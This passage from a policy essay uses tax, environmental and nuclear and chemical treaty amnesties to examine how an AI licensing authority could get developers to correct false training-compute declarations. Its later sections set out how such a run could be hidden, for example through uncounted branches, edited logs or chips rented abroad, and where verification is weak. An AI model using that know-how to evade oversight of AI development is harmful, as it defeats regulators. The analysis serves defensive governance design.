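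The window also missed at least one serious case, if the EPA's later allegations were right. In 2004 the agency accused the chemical company DuPont of failing, between 1981 and 2001, to report evidence about the risks of PFOA, a chemical used to make Teflon, including birth defects, according to the Los Angeles Times' *EPA Says DuPont Withheld Chemical’s Danger*. The amnesty had opened and closed in the middle of that period. DuPont denied breaking the law but settled for what the EPA called its largest civil administrative penalty to date. Seven of the eight counts were for failing to report substantial risks. A penalty of $6,000 or $15,000 per study is trivial for a company of DuPont's size, so it can't have been the reason the evidence stayed hidden. A company with a profitable product may care much more about what regulators, customers and injured workers would do with a study than about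 the fine for reporting it late.

When companies disclose, the authority still has to read what they send. In October 2025 the EPA (2025) announced that it had cleared a backlog of more than 3,000 chemical-risk notices and forwarded more than 900 of them to other parts of the agency.

### Old lies about offshore accounts

Many more people used the IRS's programmes for Americans with secret foreign bank accounts. Taxpayers must report income from foreign accounts and, above a low threshold, the accounts themselves. Until 2008 the IRS had little chance of finding an account in a country with strict bank secrecy. Then a former employee of the Swiss bank UBS told American investigators how the bank had helped clients evade tax. The IRS obtained a John Doe summons for UBS's records, and in 2009 UBS agreed to hand over information on thousands of accounts.

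The IRS ran a disclosure programme for offshore accounts in 2003 and opened another in March 2009, while UBS clients were wondering whether their names were on the list. Participants paid up to six years of back taxes with interest, a penalty on those taxes, and 20% of the highest balance their accounts had reached. In return, they could expect not to face prosecution. The IRS opened another temporary programme in 2011 and one with no closing date in 2012.

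By the end of 2012, the four programmes had produced more than 39,000 disclosures and over $5.5 billion, according to GAO's *Offshore Tax Evasion* (2013). *IRS to End Offshore Voluntary Disclosure Program* (2018), which announced the closure of the last programme, puts the total since 2009 at 56,000 taxpayers and $11.1 billion, an average of nearly $200,000 each. About 18,000 people came forward in 2011, but only 600 in 2017.

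Participants disclosed real evasion, and many had large accounts. GAO found a median balance of $570,000 in the cases from the 2009 programme that the IRS had closed. The 20% charge on that balance would be $114,000.

Many other people corrected their filings without joining. In a quiet disclosure, the taxpayer files amended returns and late account reports, pays the tax and interest, and hopes the IRS will not question the changes. GAO matched amended returns for 2003 to 2008 with other information the IRS held about offshore accounts and found more than 10,000 potential quiet disclosures, many more than the IRS had detected.

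An invented example shows why people might choose a quiet disclosure. A taxpayer has hidden $1 million in an account and owes $105,000 in back taxes. The 2009 programme would cost her $326,000 before interest: the back taxes, a 20% penalty on them of $21,000, and a $200,000 penalty on the account. A quiet disclosure would cost $105,000. If the IRS notices it and proves that she hid the account wilfully, it can charge her half the balance, or $500,000, for even a single year. Leaving aside the risk of prison, the programme is cheaper only if she thinks the chance of that penalty is above 44%, so she has no financial reason to join if the IRS rarely detects quiet disclosures.

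She could also start reporting the account this year and say nothing about earlier years. GAO noted that the number of taxpayers reporting foreign accounts nearly doubled between 2007 and 2010, to 516,000, and that the IRS hadn't examined whether those reporting for the first time were avoiding what they owed for earlier years.

Johannesen, Langetieg, Reck and colleagues (2020), in *Taxing Hidden Wealth*, used confidential tax records to estimate how much of this increase enforcement caused. They concluded that enforcement led about 50,000 people to report accounts, often in tax havens, worth roughly $100 billion. Most of these people stayed outside the disclosure programmes and never admitted wrongdoing. Reported investment income rose by $2 billion to $4 billion a year, adding $0.6 billion to $1.2 billion in annual tax.

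So most of them stopped lying but didn't correct their old lies. That's a reasonable result for a tax authority, which collects tax on the accounts from then on. It would be less satisfactory for AI licences, because a developer could quietly report the correct compute for its next model while the previous one stayed on the market with its false figure and lighter safety tests.

It is hard to say how much of this the leniency itself achieved, because the estimate covers the whole package, including the UBS case, new agreements with other countries and the amnesty. Secret accounts that seemed safe in 2007 looked much less safe in 2009, and in Kaplow and Shavell's model that alone would make people willing to pay more to confess. Without the UBS case, the same offer might have attracted very few people.

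### New lies and repeated amnesties

Langenmayr (2017), in *Voluntary Disclosure of Evaded Taxes*, asked whether the 2009 programme also encouraged new evasion. In her model, people are more willing to evade tax if they know they can confess for a smaller penalty when detection becomes more likely. A government may still raise more revenue by offering leniency, because it collects from people who confess and spends less on finding them. She tested the prediction about evasion using money held in tax havens as a sign of evasion, and found that evasion rose after the programme began.

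This is the most direct evidence that leniency can produce new false statements, but it is much weaker than the evidence that leniency corrects old ones. Money in a tax haven isn't necessarily hidden from the IRS, and the programme began during a financial crisis, when people were moving money for many other reasons. The two studies' results don't conflict, because tens of thousands of people could have started reporting old accounts while others became less worried about hiding new money.

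Even an unexpected amnesty can encourage later lies, by teaching people to expect another. Suppose evading tax carries an expected penalty of 20, and a taxpayer thinks there is a probability *a* that a window with a penalty of only 5 will open before anyone catches him. His expected penalty is now

20(1 − a) + 5a = 20 − 15a

A taxpayer who would gain 14 by evading pays his taxes unless he thinks the chance of another window, *a*, is above 40%.

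Expecting another amnesty also makes people less willing to use the current one. If today's amnesty charges 15 and staying silent costs 20, our evader should confess now. But if he sees a 50% chance of a later amnesty that charges 5, waiting costs him only 12.5 on average. If he expects the later one to charge 18, at the same odds, waiting costs 19 and he confesses now. An authority that keeps improving its offer to attract people who ignored the last one therefore gives everyone a reason to wait.

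The IRS seems to have understood this, at least at first. It raised the charge on the account balance from 20% in 2009 to 25% in 2011 and 27.5% in 2012. From 2014 it charged 50% if the account was at a bank already publicly under investigation. But that same year it expanded a much cheaper procedure for people who certified that their failure to report hadn't been wilful. They paid 5% of the balance, or nothing if they lived abroad. About 65,000 people had used this procedure by 2018, more than had used the main programme. The IRS had good reason to treat honest mistakes more gently, but people who had paid 20% in 2009 might well have regretted not waiting. People whose failure to report had been wilful could also save a lot of money by falsely certifying that it wasn't.

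Many American states have offered several tax amnesties. *The Revenue Impact of Repeated Tax Amnesties* (Luitel and Sobel, 2007) found that later amnesties brought in less money than a state's first and did more damage to its revenue in the long run. We would expect this if taxpayers learn to wait for the next amnesty, although a state might also offer a second amnesty because its tax revenue is already in trouble.

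In a laboratory experiment, *Amazing Grace* (Alm, McKee and Beck, 1990), participants reported less of their income on average after an amnesty, but more if stricter enforcement followed it. That fits the usual advice to announce an amnesty together with a permanent increase in detection, so that people believe there won't be another. Taxpayers probably know that governments find the amnesty easier to deliver than the increase in detection.

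### Who confesses to the EPA, and what they do next

Since 1995 the EPA's Audit Policy has also reduced fines for companies that find and report their own violations. The normal fine has one part for the seriousness of the violation and another that takes away what the company gained from it. Suppose these are $100,000 and $20,000. A company that finds the violation through a systematic audit, reports it within 21 days and meets the other conditions pays only the $20,000. If it found the violation by chance, it can still get 75% off the $100,000, and pays $45,000 in total.

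The policy avoids a problem with the Justice Department's test for voluntary disclosure. The policy excludes violations that a company found through legally required monitoring, but a company that discovers it never filed a required report can still qualify. An AI licensing authority could borrow this distinction and ask whether the developer had to carry out the check that exposed the error, instead of whether it had to report the correct figure.

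Companies worry that an audit will create evidence against them. *Big Field, Small Potatoes* (Pfaff and Sanchirico, 2004) explains that what an audit finds may lead an unhappy employee to blow the whistle, and that even loyal employees may have to testify. The audit's records could also end up with a plaintiff or the EPA. The Audit Policy reduces the fine but leaves most of these risks.

Pfaff and Sanchirico found that companies mostly disclosed minor violations. Compared with the cases the EPA found itself, the disclosed ones were more likely to concern missing or faulty reports and less likely to concern pollution. This is encouraging for an AI amnesty, since its purpose would be to correct bad paperwork. But the policy seems to have attracted mainly violations like a missing form about a properly stored chemical, which is very different from a form that hides a dangerous release.

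The EPA did particularly well when it focused on one kind of missing report. In its nitrate initiative, nearly 600 companies agreed to audit more than 1,000 facilities and paid just over $1.4 million in total, or less than $2,500 per company. The share of facilities reporting nitrate compounds as required rose from 60% to 98%, according to EPA's *EPCRA Enforcement Results*. The EPA could calculate those percentages only because it had some idea of who should have been reporting. Tax officials know less than that about secret accounts, as do competition authorities about cartels.

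Short and Toffel (2008), in *Coerced Confessions*, combined data on disclosures with facilities' enforcement histories to study which facilities used the Audit Policy. Facilities were more likely to disclose violations if regulators had recently taken enforcement measures against them, and if they had immunity from prosecution for what they disclosed. Both the threat and the leniency therefore mattered, as in the models. These disclosures all concerned violations that had already happened.

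Short and Toffel's *Coming Clean and Cleaning Up* (2011) compared facilities that had disclosed violations with similar ones that hadn't. The facilities that disclosed went on to comply better and had a better environmental record. Regulators also shifted their attention away from them, and Short and Toffel concluded that this lighter treatment was justified on average. This is evidence against one kind of gaming, in which a firm confesses to something small to avoid inspections while it breaks other rules. It doesn't settle whether the policy made firms that never confessed more careless.

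The average also hides some differences. *Making Self-Regulation More Than Merely Symbolic* (2010) followed facilities covered by the Clean Air Act from 1993 to 2003. Those that had promised to police themselves were more likely to do so if regulators watched them closely, and if they had made the promise without an explicit threat of punishment. Facilities with a poor compliance record were significantly less likely to follow through. Threatening firms may therefore produce more confessions, but from firms that improve less. Regulators should keep inspecting firms with poor records after they confess.

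## States that corrected false declarations to treaty inspectors

Every authority described so far can fine a company that lies to it. An international body that licensed AI models might also receive statements from governments, which it couldn't fine. Two treaty organisations already work under this limit. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks that states without nuclear weapons declare all their nuclear material and keep it out of bombs. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) checks that its members declare their chemical weapons and destroy them.

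If a state breaks its agreement with the IAEA, the agency's Board of Governors, a group of member states, can report it to the UN Security Council. The OPCW's members can suspend an offending state's vote. Neither organisation has a leniency policy, so a state considering a confession has to guess how other governments will react.

### South Africa's bombs

South Africa built six nuclear weapons and the core of a seventh. In February 1990 its president, F. W. de Klerk, ordered their destruction, and by 6 September 1991 their highly enriched uranium was back with the state's Atomic Energy Corporation. South Africa's agreement with the IAEA took effect ten days later. In October it declared its nuclear material but did not mention that it had built nuclear weapons.

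The declaration covered what South Africa held on 30 September, by which time the weapons no longer existed. The IAEA's *The Denuclearization of Africa* (1993) concludes that all the enriched uranium from the weapons programme was under inspection from the start. So the inventory seems to have been accurate, and South Africa had hidden only the fact that it had once built weapons. In September 1992 the inspectors reported no evidence that the lists of facilities and material were incomplete, which was probably correct, although they had missed the former weapons programme.

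But the uranium accounts didn't add up. Natural uranium is about 0.7% uranium-235, the isotope that bombs need in much higher concentrations. An enrichment plant only sorts the isotopes, so all the uranium-235 that goes in must come out, either in the enriched product or in the waste. Suppose a plant takes in 100 tonnes of natural uranium, containing about 700 kg of uranium-235, and declares products and waste that contain 670 kg. The missing 30 kg could be a measurement error, or it could be roughly enough for a bomb. Both of South Africa's enrichment plants had gaps of this kind. (An AI authority could try to balance a data centre's chip-hours against its declared training in a similar way.)

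De Klerk revealed South Africa's nuclear weapons programme to parliament on 24 March 1993. It isn't clear why he chose that moment. His government was negotiating the end of white minority rule, and inspectors were still asking about the plant that had enriched uranium for the bombs. Two of them were at the Atomic Energy Corporation that day.

He invited the IAEA to check his account and promised access to any site connected with the programme. Inspectors checked many thousands of the plant's operating records, and the gap shrank until ordinary uncertainty in old records could explain it. They also estimated how much highly enriched uranium the plant could have made, audited the transfers to and from the state arms company, and compared serial numbers on surviving weapon parts with the weapons' logbooks. Everything matched. But nobody had recorded how much natural and depleted uranium went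 into the programme, because officials had regarded it as ordinary metal. The gap at the second, larger plant was still unresolved that September.

South Africa had also destroyed most of the programme's documents in the week before the announcement. Bomb designs are dangerous to keep, and the inspectors themselves recommended destroying what was left, so this was not necessarily an attempt to hide evidence. According to *South Africa* (1993), a note written six days after the speech, the government said it had already destroyed every component, drawing and computer program, but some damaged components, photographs and drawings were still there in April. The inspectors asked South Africa to keep the archive records for three more months in case they had further questions.

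South Africa was not penalised. The IAEA's General Conference, in which all members vote, took note of the findings and asked South Africa to continue its transparency. The account was better tested in 1994, when the government's former opponents took power, and no hidden weapons are publicly known to have turned up since. But South Africa had built its bombs before it joined the treaty, so it probably had no serious violation to confess. Its friendly reception is therefore weak evidence of how states would treat one that had lied.

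### South Korea's experiments

South Korea filed false statements. In April and May 1982, scientists at a research reactor in Seoul dissolved a small bundle of irradiated fuel to study how to separate plutonium from uranium. An inventory dated 31 May listed the bundle as still inside the reactor. The following year South Korea reported it as discarded and never irradiated.

A plutonium separation experiment in South Korea went undetected for 15 years. In November 1997, inspectors found two particles containing plutonium in samples from the laboratory, according to the IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement in the Republic of Korea* (2004). The sampling technique was new, so they treated the result with caution. When they raised it with South Korea in 1999, the country did not acknowledge separating any plutonium. A second set of samples confirmed the finding in October 2003,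 and South Korea admitted the experiment in March 2004.

South Korea also had a laser laboratory, which inspectors asked to visit in December 2002 and April 2003. It refused both times. In February 2004 it came under the Additional Protocol, an agreement that requires a state to declare more of its nuclear activities and lets inspectors visit more places. South Korea then let inspectors into the laboratory but didn't allow them to take samples until it had filed its new declaration. It also continued to say that the laser research involved no nuclear material. In the declaration, filed on 23 August, it admitted that scientists had enriched uranium there in 2000. They had made only 200 milligrams, enriched to an average of about 10% uranium-235, though some of it reached 77%.

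More admissions followed:

| Hidden activity | Admitted | What happened first |
|---|---|---|
| Plutonium separation, 1982 | March 2004 | Inspectors found traces in 1997 and confirmed them in 2003 |
| Laser enrichment, 2000 | August 2004 | The new declaration fell due |
| Some of the work on making uranium metal | August to November 2004 | Inspectors visited the sites |
| Chemical enrichment, 1979–81 | October 2004 | Inspectors asked about published information |

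The laser enrichment was the only activity South Korea disclosed to the IAEA before inspectors had specific evidence of it, and they were about to start taking samples. So South Korea mostly admitted what inspectors had found or probably would have found soon. It also understated the laser work at first. It declared three experiments, but inspectors counted at least ten related ones conducted between 1993 and 2000.

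The government said it had only learned of the enrichment in June 2004. That may be true, since it also said that the institute's president alone had authorised the work, which involved about 14 scientists. As with bribery and export violations, the people who confessed may not have committed the violation. It is less clear whether the officials who turned the inspectors away in 2002 knew what was in the laboratory.

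The IAEA could not check some of South Korea's account. South Korea had dismantled its uranium-metal laboratories in 1994, so the agency could not confirm how much they had produced. Samples of uranium that supposedly came from a disused coal mine turned out to be depleted uranium, a by-product of enrichment that does not occur naturally.

On 26 November 2004 the IAEA Board called South Korea's failure to report its experiments a serious concern (IAEA, 2004). But it noted that the quantities were small, that nothing suggested the experiments had continued, and that South Korea was cooperating. It didn't declare the country non-compliant or report it to the Security Council. According to the Nautilus Institute's *South Korea’s Nuclear Mis-Adventures*, most analysts had expected South Korea to comply strictly because a spotless record was so valuable to a country with nuclear power.

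### Libya's two confessions

On 19 December 2003, Libya announced that it was giving up its programmes to develop nuclear and other banned weapons. Muammar Gaddafi wanted to stop being an international outcast and restore relations with Western governments, according to Asharq Al-Awsat (2014). He also had reason to think the programmes were being discovered, because in October American and European authorities had intercepted a ship carrying parts for uranium-enrichment centrifuges to Libya. Libya had ordered 10,000 centrifuges from the network of A. Q. Khan, a Pakistani engineer. It had also received documents on how to design and build a bomb.

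In a March 2004 resolution, the Board found Libya non-compliant but commended it for acting to correct this, and reported it to the Security Council "for information purposes only". UN Secretary-General Annan (2004) forwarded the resolution to the Council in *Letter dated 11 March 2004 from the Secretary-General*. The United States lifted most of its trade sanctions on Libya that year.

Libya let inspectors go further than its agreements required. They could also question its suppliers, whose role was a little like that of a cartel partner. Two people who had worked for an intermediary company told the inspectors that Libya had tried to buy designs for several nuclear facilities, including a plant for heavy water, which some reactors use. The history Libya supplied in December 2003 didn't mention these attempts, and Libya acknowledged the heavy-water effort when asked. That effort hadn't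 got very far, so Libya may just have forgotten to mention it.

The IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2008) distinguishes two levels of confidence in a state's account. An account is "consistent" if it agrees with the inspectors' findings and everything else they know. It is "not inconsistent" if they have too little information to confirm it but nothing credible that contradicts it. The report rated Libya's account of its centrifuge orders after 2000 "consistent", but rated its account as a whole "not inconsistent" because the programme had been secret for two decades and had left few documents.

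In January 2004 Libya declared nearly 25 tonnes of mustard agent stored in bulk, several thousand empty bombs and several production facilities, according to the OPCW's *Libya Completes Destruction of Its Category 1 Chemical Weapons* (2014). It destroyed the bombs within weeks and began destroying the mustard agent in 2010, while inspectors verified the work.

After rebels overthrew Gaddafi in 2011, Libya's new government found chemical weapons that he hadn't declared. It reported them in November, and inspectors confirmed the find in January (OPCW, 2012). Libya eventually destroyed 517 artillery shells, eight bombs and 45 bomb components filled with mustard agent, according to Libya Herald's *Libya destroys all useable chemical weapons* (2014).

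The filled munitions that Gaddafi had not declared held about 1.6 tonnes of mustard agent, according to the OPCW's *Libya Completes Destruction of Its Bulk Sulfur Mustard Stockpile* (2013). The Arms Control Association's *Libya Finishes Destroying Mustard Agent* gives the corrected total for the most dangerous category as 26.3 tonnes, so he had left out only about 6% by weight. A check based on total tonnage would have made his declaration look almost complete, even though he had declared bulk chemicals and empty bombs and kept back the weapons that were already loaded.

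Libya's new government had no reason to protect Gaddafi's reputation, and Germany, Canada and the United States helped it destroy the weapons. NATO's 2011 intervention against Gaddafi, who had given up his nuclear programme eight years earlier, may have discouraged other rulers from doing the same.

### Syria's twenty amendments

Syria joined the Chemical Weapons Convention in September 2013, weeks after a sarin attack on Ghouta, near Damascus. The United States was threatening air strikes, and Syria agreed to hand over its stockpile to avoid them, according to Arab News' *Undeclared chemical weapons found in Syria*. International teams removed 1,308 tonnes of chemical agents. Yet later investigations found that Bashar al-Assad's government had kept sarin, chlorine and mustard agent and used them during the civil war, according to the Arms Control Association's *Syria Pursues Plan to Complete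 CW Elimination*.

OPCW inspectors began questioning Syria's chemical weapons declaration in 2014. By October 2024, Syria had amended it 20 times, each time admitting something new, according to the human rights group SNHR. Inspectors were finding gaps throughout this period, so most of the amendments were probably responses to what they had already found. They listed 26 unresolved issues and had settled only seven by May 2026. The amendments may have made the declaration more accurate, but they also let Assad look cooperative while he kept what he had not declared.

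In July 2020 the OPCW's Executive Council gave Syria 90 days to declare its remaining weapons and resolve the open issues. Syria did neither, and in April 2021 the other members suspended some of its rights, including its vote, which was a very small penalty for a government fighting for survival.

After Assad fell in December 2024, the new authorities let inspectors back in, and the OPCW's *Progress in the Elimination of the Syrian Chemical Weapons Programme* (2026) describes what they found. Syria had declared 26 locations, but inspectors had information about more than 100 others that might have been involved. By May 2026 they had visited over 20 sites, taken samples and interviewed former weapons experts. That month they found dozens of undeclared bombs and rockets and thousands of pages of documents. Some of the rockets were of the type used at Ghouta, according to Global Issues' *Undeclared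 chemical weapons found in Syria* (2026).

Willingness to correct a declaration isn't enough if the people who wrote it have gone. Syria's new government had to search for weapons whose locations it often didn't know. In Aleppo, 75 undeclared cylinders disappeared from a site after somebody had reported them to the OPCW, and the army opened an investigation. Syria's ambassador to the OPCW, Mohamad Katoub, told the Arms Control Association that he doubted a completely accurate declaration would ever be possible (*New Chemical Weapons Cache Uncovered in Syria*). By October 2026, Syria had handed over about 100,000 documents (Jeles, *Syria submits 100,000 documents on deposed regime’s chemical program*, 2026). Inspectors had verified the destruction of 42 of the bombs in August (Asharq Al-Awsat, *OPCW Praises Damascus Authorities for Addressing Legacy of Assad-Era Chemical Weapons*, 2026).

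Checking all this is expensive. Governments have given or promised €64.3 million for the OPCW's missions in Syria, on top of more than €48 million for the original destruction effort.

### Why some states told more than others

States tended to admit more when they had less to give up. South Africa's admission and Libya's admission about its nuclear programme came closest to being complete. South Africa had already destroyed its bombs, and Libya, as far as inspectors could tell, had enriched no uranium in two decades of work. The new governments of Libya and Syria did not want to keep the old chemical weapons and could blame their predecessors for them. Assad still wanted his sarin and admitted as little as he could. South Korea fits this pattern less well, because it had apparently abandoned its experiments but still waited for inspectors to ask about most of them.

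If this pattern holds, an amnesty that promises mild treatment might not be enough to make a developer or government confess to a hidden AI training run, because it would usually want to keep using the model.

But these are only four states, and nobody knows how many others have lied without confessing or getting caught. The serious omissions in Libya and Syria became fully known only after a change of government. If Gaddafi had stayed in power, his chemical declaration of 2004 might still count as a success.

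Politics influenced every decision, so it is also hard to say how much a confession helped. The Board found Libya non-compliant but not South Korea, although South Korea had enriched uranium and separated plutonium, while Libya had separated only a little plutonium and apparently enriched nothing. The Board could defend the difference, since Libya wanted a bomb and South Korea's experiments were tiny. But South Korea was also an American ally with a large civilian nuclear industry. A year earlier, in a resolution published by the Acronym Institute, the Board had noted "with the gravest concern" that Iran had enriched uranium and separated plutonium in undeclared facilities. Iran's programme was much larger, so that comparison doesn't settle the question either.

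The rules were even more flexible for Syria. Under the 2021 decision, it could regain its rights only after completing every measure the OPCW had demanded. In November 2025, members let the Executive Council restore those rights on the basis of "any progress made", and added that this set no precedent. In late May 2026, Syria hadn't completed any of the measures. It got its vote back six weeks later, as Euronews reported in *Global chemical weapons watchdog reinstates Syria’s voting rights* (2026).

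That was probably a sensible way to treat a new government that was helping inspectors find its predecessor's weapons, but it gives the next state very little to rely on. American cartel members had the same problem before the 1993 leniency reform. A state that confesses has to persuade dozens of governments, some of them its rivals, and can't get a promise from any of them in advance.

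## How likely a concealed training run is to come to light

South Korea admitted its plutonium experiment after inspectors found traces of it. A training run leaves no such residue, but it occupies thousands of chips, uses a lot of electricity and involves many people, any of which could expose it. Whether an amnesty works depends on the chance of exposure. In the earlier example with a fine of 100 and a collateral cost of 25, even full immunity worked only if the chance of being caught was at least 20%.

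Nobody has measured how likely a concealed training run is to come to light, and most research on checking AI developers' claims is about treaties between states. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) separates inspectors' task of finding any hidden data centres from their task of establishing what the known ones were used for.

### Finding the chips

Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, estimate which groups of chips governments could find. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that wants governments to halt the development of superintelligent AI, and their paper includes a draft treaty for doing so. They measure computing power in units of one H100, an Nvidia chip that cost about $30,000 in 2025. They optimistically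 assume that an H100 performs about 10^15 operations a second.

The developer in the running example declared 9 × 10^25 operations out of 1.6 × 10^26, so it has to hide 7 × 10^25. This is how long that work would take:

| H100s | Time needed for 7 × 10^25 operations | Could governments find the chips? |
|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 8 days | Yes, they are hard to hide |
| 10,000 | 81 days | Probably |
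| 1,000 | 2.2 years | Unclear |
| 100 | 22 years | Finding them gets difficult below this size |

A developer in a hurry therefore needs a cluster that governments could probably find. Sites with more than 10,000 H100s have electrical substations and give off heat that satellites can detect. For smaller sites, officials would rely more on sales records, which are useful because few companies make the chips. The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI* puts one manufacturer's share of the most advanced AI chips at about 90%. But the records don't show where every chip ended up. Scher and colleagues think smugglers have probably brought between 100,000 and a million H100s into China.

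A developer could also spread a run over several sites. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) warn that groups of perhaps 5,000 chips each might carry out a large run together. They would rather track chips from the factory onwards than search for secret buildings.

A false licence statement rarely requires a secret building, though. The developer in the example left out abandoned training branches and a teacher model, which probably ran on the same chips as everything else. A satellite photograph wouldn't reveal these omissions, because it would only show a data centre that everyone already knew about.

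### Finding out what the chips did

Scher and Thiergart describe a method called compute accounting, in which a data centre keeps a register of its chips' work and uses it to show that too few chip-hours are left over for a violation. At the speed assumed above, the declared training takes 25 million chip-hours, and all the training, including the concealed part, takes about 44 million. Suppose the developer used 60 million chip-hours in all and reports 25 million for the declared training, 33 million for serving customers and 2 million for small experiments. These figures account for all 60 million, so the 19 million hidden hours must be listed under the other two categories, almost all of them under serving customers. The authority can then ask for the customer records and rerun a sample of the listed jobs to see whether the results match.

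Re-running jobs requires a data centre that both sides trust with the developer's secrets, and none exists yet. Baker and colleagues list six layers of verification, each of which could in principle detect violations without the others:

| Layer | What it could reveal | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Security features built into chips | A record of what each chip did | Unsolved technical problems, and some chips may need replacing |
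| Taps on the network between chips | Whether the data traffic fits the declared work | The strongest versions need redesigned hardware |
| Power meters and other sensors | Whether the declared work accounts for all the chips' activity | Unsolved technical problems |
| Whistleblower programmes | Anything the staff know | Depends on how many people know, and how loyal they are |
| Interviews with staff | Contradictions between accounts | Some people lie well |
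| National intelligence | Anything an agency can collect | Outsiders find it hard to check |

Only the last three are available soon. Baker and colleagues expect that a determined government could get around the technical layers until researchers improve them substantially. In *Verification for International AI Governance*, Harack, Trager and colleagues similarly judge that states couldn't verify rules on data-centre computation today, but could after five years of serious effort. They also think intelligence agencies can see only broad features of another country's AI work, such as its investments in chips and power. Those wouldn't reveal an uncounted teacher model.

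Both studies deliberately assume a hard case. Baker and colleagues consider a state that conspires with its chip designers, cloud companies and developers to deceive a foreign inspector. A national authority dealing with one dishonest company has an easier job, since it can usually trust the company that rents out the chips. Baker and colleagues point out that an inspector who trusts the counters already built into the chips doesn't need special sensors. So the same false figure might be fairly easy for a national regulator to detect but very hard for an international one if the developer's government is helping to hide it.

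Cloud companies could also check statements before training starts. The UN Scientific Advisory Board describes a system in which a developer notifies its government or an international body of a large training run, and the cloud company confirms the notification before providing the chips. The company would know how many chips its customer rented and for how long, which sets an upper limit on the training compute it supplied. It might not know how much of that time was used for training. It also wouldn't know what the customer rented elsewhere, and the Board warns that developers can rent capacity in other countries to avoid checks. The system would not cover training in a developer's own data centres.

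On-site inspections would be of limited help. Under MIRI's draft, a country must admit inspectors to a suspected site within 24 hours, but the United States and China must both approve the visit, and no country has to accept more than 20 visits a year. Inspectors can count chips when they arrive, but to detect a run that ended months earlier they need the logs, which the developer has had months to edit.

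### What the model gives away

Anyone can test a released model, and a surprisingly capable one might raise suspicion, but capability is a poor guide to how much compute was used in training. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the compute needed to reach a given level of capability falls by a factor of three every year. At that rate, better methods would make up the difference in the example, where the true total is about 1.8 times the declared one, in about six months. A developer whose model seems too capable for the declared 9 × 10^25 operations can therefore say that it has good researchers. If the developer had hidden nine tenths of the run, the model's capability would be harder to explain, because the developer would be claiming two years of progress that nobody else had made.

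A model that stays inside the company doesn't provide even this clue. Baker and colleagues note that the wider effects of a violation could take longer to appear if the developer uses the model only internally, such as for AI research.

Leaving aside reports by employees, the chance of exposure today is probably high for a secret data centre with tens of thousands of chips. It is moderate for an undeclared run on rented chips, if the authority asks the cloud company for its records. It is low, perhaps a few per cent, for uncounted branches on the developer's own chips, and leaving these out is also the easiest false statement to make.

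### The people who know

Suppose each person who knows about a false figure has a 1% chance of reporting it, independently of the others. If five people know, the chance that at least one reports it is 5%. If 50 know, it is 39%. The DeepSeek-V3 paper lists 199 authors, according to Scher and colleagues. If that many people knew, the chance would be 86%.

This overstates the authority's chances, because colleagues influence each other and usually share the same loyalties. Also, two hundred people may know that the company trained a teacher model, but perhaps only five know that the licence application left it out. The engineers know about the runs and the lawyers know what the company filed, but a whistleblower needs to know both. An authority could easily change this by requiring the developer to show its compute declaration to everyone who worked on the model. Itemising the declaration would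 also help, since an engineer can't tell from a single total whether it includes a particular run.

*Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office From 30 Case Studies* (Beri and Baker, 2026) provides some evidence on who reports wrongdoing and when. It studies 30 cases drawn at random from two public lists of notable whistleblowers. The cases date from 1978 to 2020 and come from 15 industries. Fraud and safety violations were the most common kinds of wrongdoing.

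At least 90% of the whistleblowers were insiders, and about four fifths of these were mid-level employees or executives. At least two thirds first reported the problem within a year of discovering it. Half of them went first to someone inside the organisation, but at least 83% eventually reported it outside. In the 19 cases where the wrongdoing was continuing and had a known end date, it typically lasted about three years, long enough for an AI developer to release several generations of models.

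At least 87% of the 30 whistleblowers seem to have acted partly for moral reasons, and at least a third also had a grudge. Money played a part in 27% of cases, but this is probably not a fair test of rewards, because only four of the 30 used a legal procedure that could have paid them. Employers or others retaliated against 57% to 67% (the sources were unclear in some cases), and at least four received death threats. Apart from retaliation, the main deterrents were social pressure and doubt that anyone would act on the report.

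A developer can't use these figures to estimate how likely its own staff are to talk, because every whistleblower in the sample eventually succeeded and most became well known. Beri and Baker considered colleagues who stayed silent, but nobody knows how many people discovered similar wrongdoing elsewhere and told no one. The prominence of these cases probably also explains why only 13% of the whistleblowers sought anonymity, since an anonymous source makes a less memorable story.

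Most of Beri and Baker's advice for an AI whistleblower office is meant to address what deters people from reporting. They would ban retaliation, offer witness protection to people who receive threats, and let people report anonymously through a lawyer or a secure website. The office would also need enough staff to act on the tips it receives. In fiscal year 2024 the SEC received about 25,000 tips and paid awards to 47 people, and critics say its team of 30 to 50 is far too small. Beri and Baker also suggest an advice service for employees who aren't sure whether they have seen a violation. This would be particularly useful for compute figures, because an engineer may not know whether abandoned branches of a training run count towards the total.

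### Giving the developer a rival

A developer that understated its own compute has no cartel partner to fear, but a reward could turn its employees into rivals.

Take the developer with a possible fine of 100 and a collateral cost of 25. If there is a 10% chance that the authority catches it without help from an insider, silence costs 12.5 on average. Confessing with full immunity costs 25, so it stays silent. Now let q be the chance that an employee reports it. The total chance of exposure is

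1 − 0.9(1 − q)

which reaches 20% when q is about 11%. Above that, the developer should confess. The reward doesn't have to persuade most of the staff to report, or even to be paid very often, as long as the company's lawyers believe that somebody might claim it.

Beri and Baker recommend paying whistleblowers a share of the penalty, as the SEC does with its awards of 10% to 30%, and possibly a larger share because AI employees may be giving up very lucrative careers. Under California's maximum of $1 million per violation, an SEC-style award would be $100,000 to $300,000, which might not cover a year's pay for a senior researcher. A 10% share of the €600 million EU fine in the earlier example would be €60 million. When fines are small, a percentage reward is almost useless, and the authority would have to pay fixed sums instead. The reward must also stay below the penalty. Otherwise, as Beri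 and Baker note, the company and the whistleblower could break the rule together, collect the reward and share what was left after the fine.

The authority would also have to decide whether an employee who complains internally still gets a reward if the company then confesses. If not, employees will skip the internal complaint and go straight to the authority. The company then gets no warning, and the authority receives fewer voluntary corrections. Paying an employee whose complaint led to the company's confession would avoid this.

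Another question is whether to pay someone who helped prepare the false figure. Between 20% and 33% of the whistleblowers in the sample were complicit in the wrongdoing. Excluding them would rule out some of the best witnesses, and Angelucci and Han's model supports giving them immunity. But a large reward might tempt an employee to let a false statement go through and report it later.

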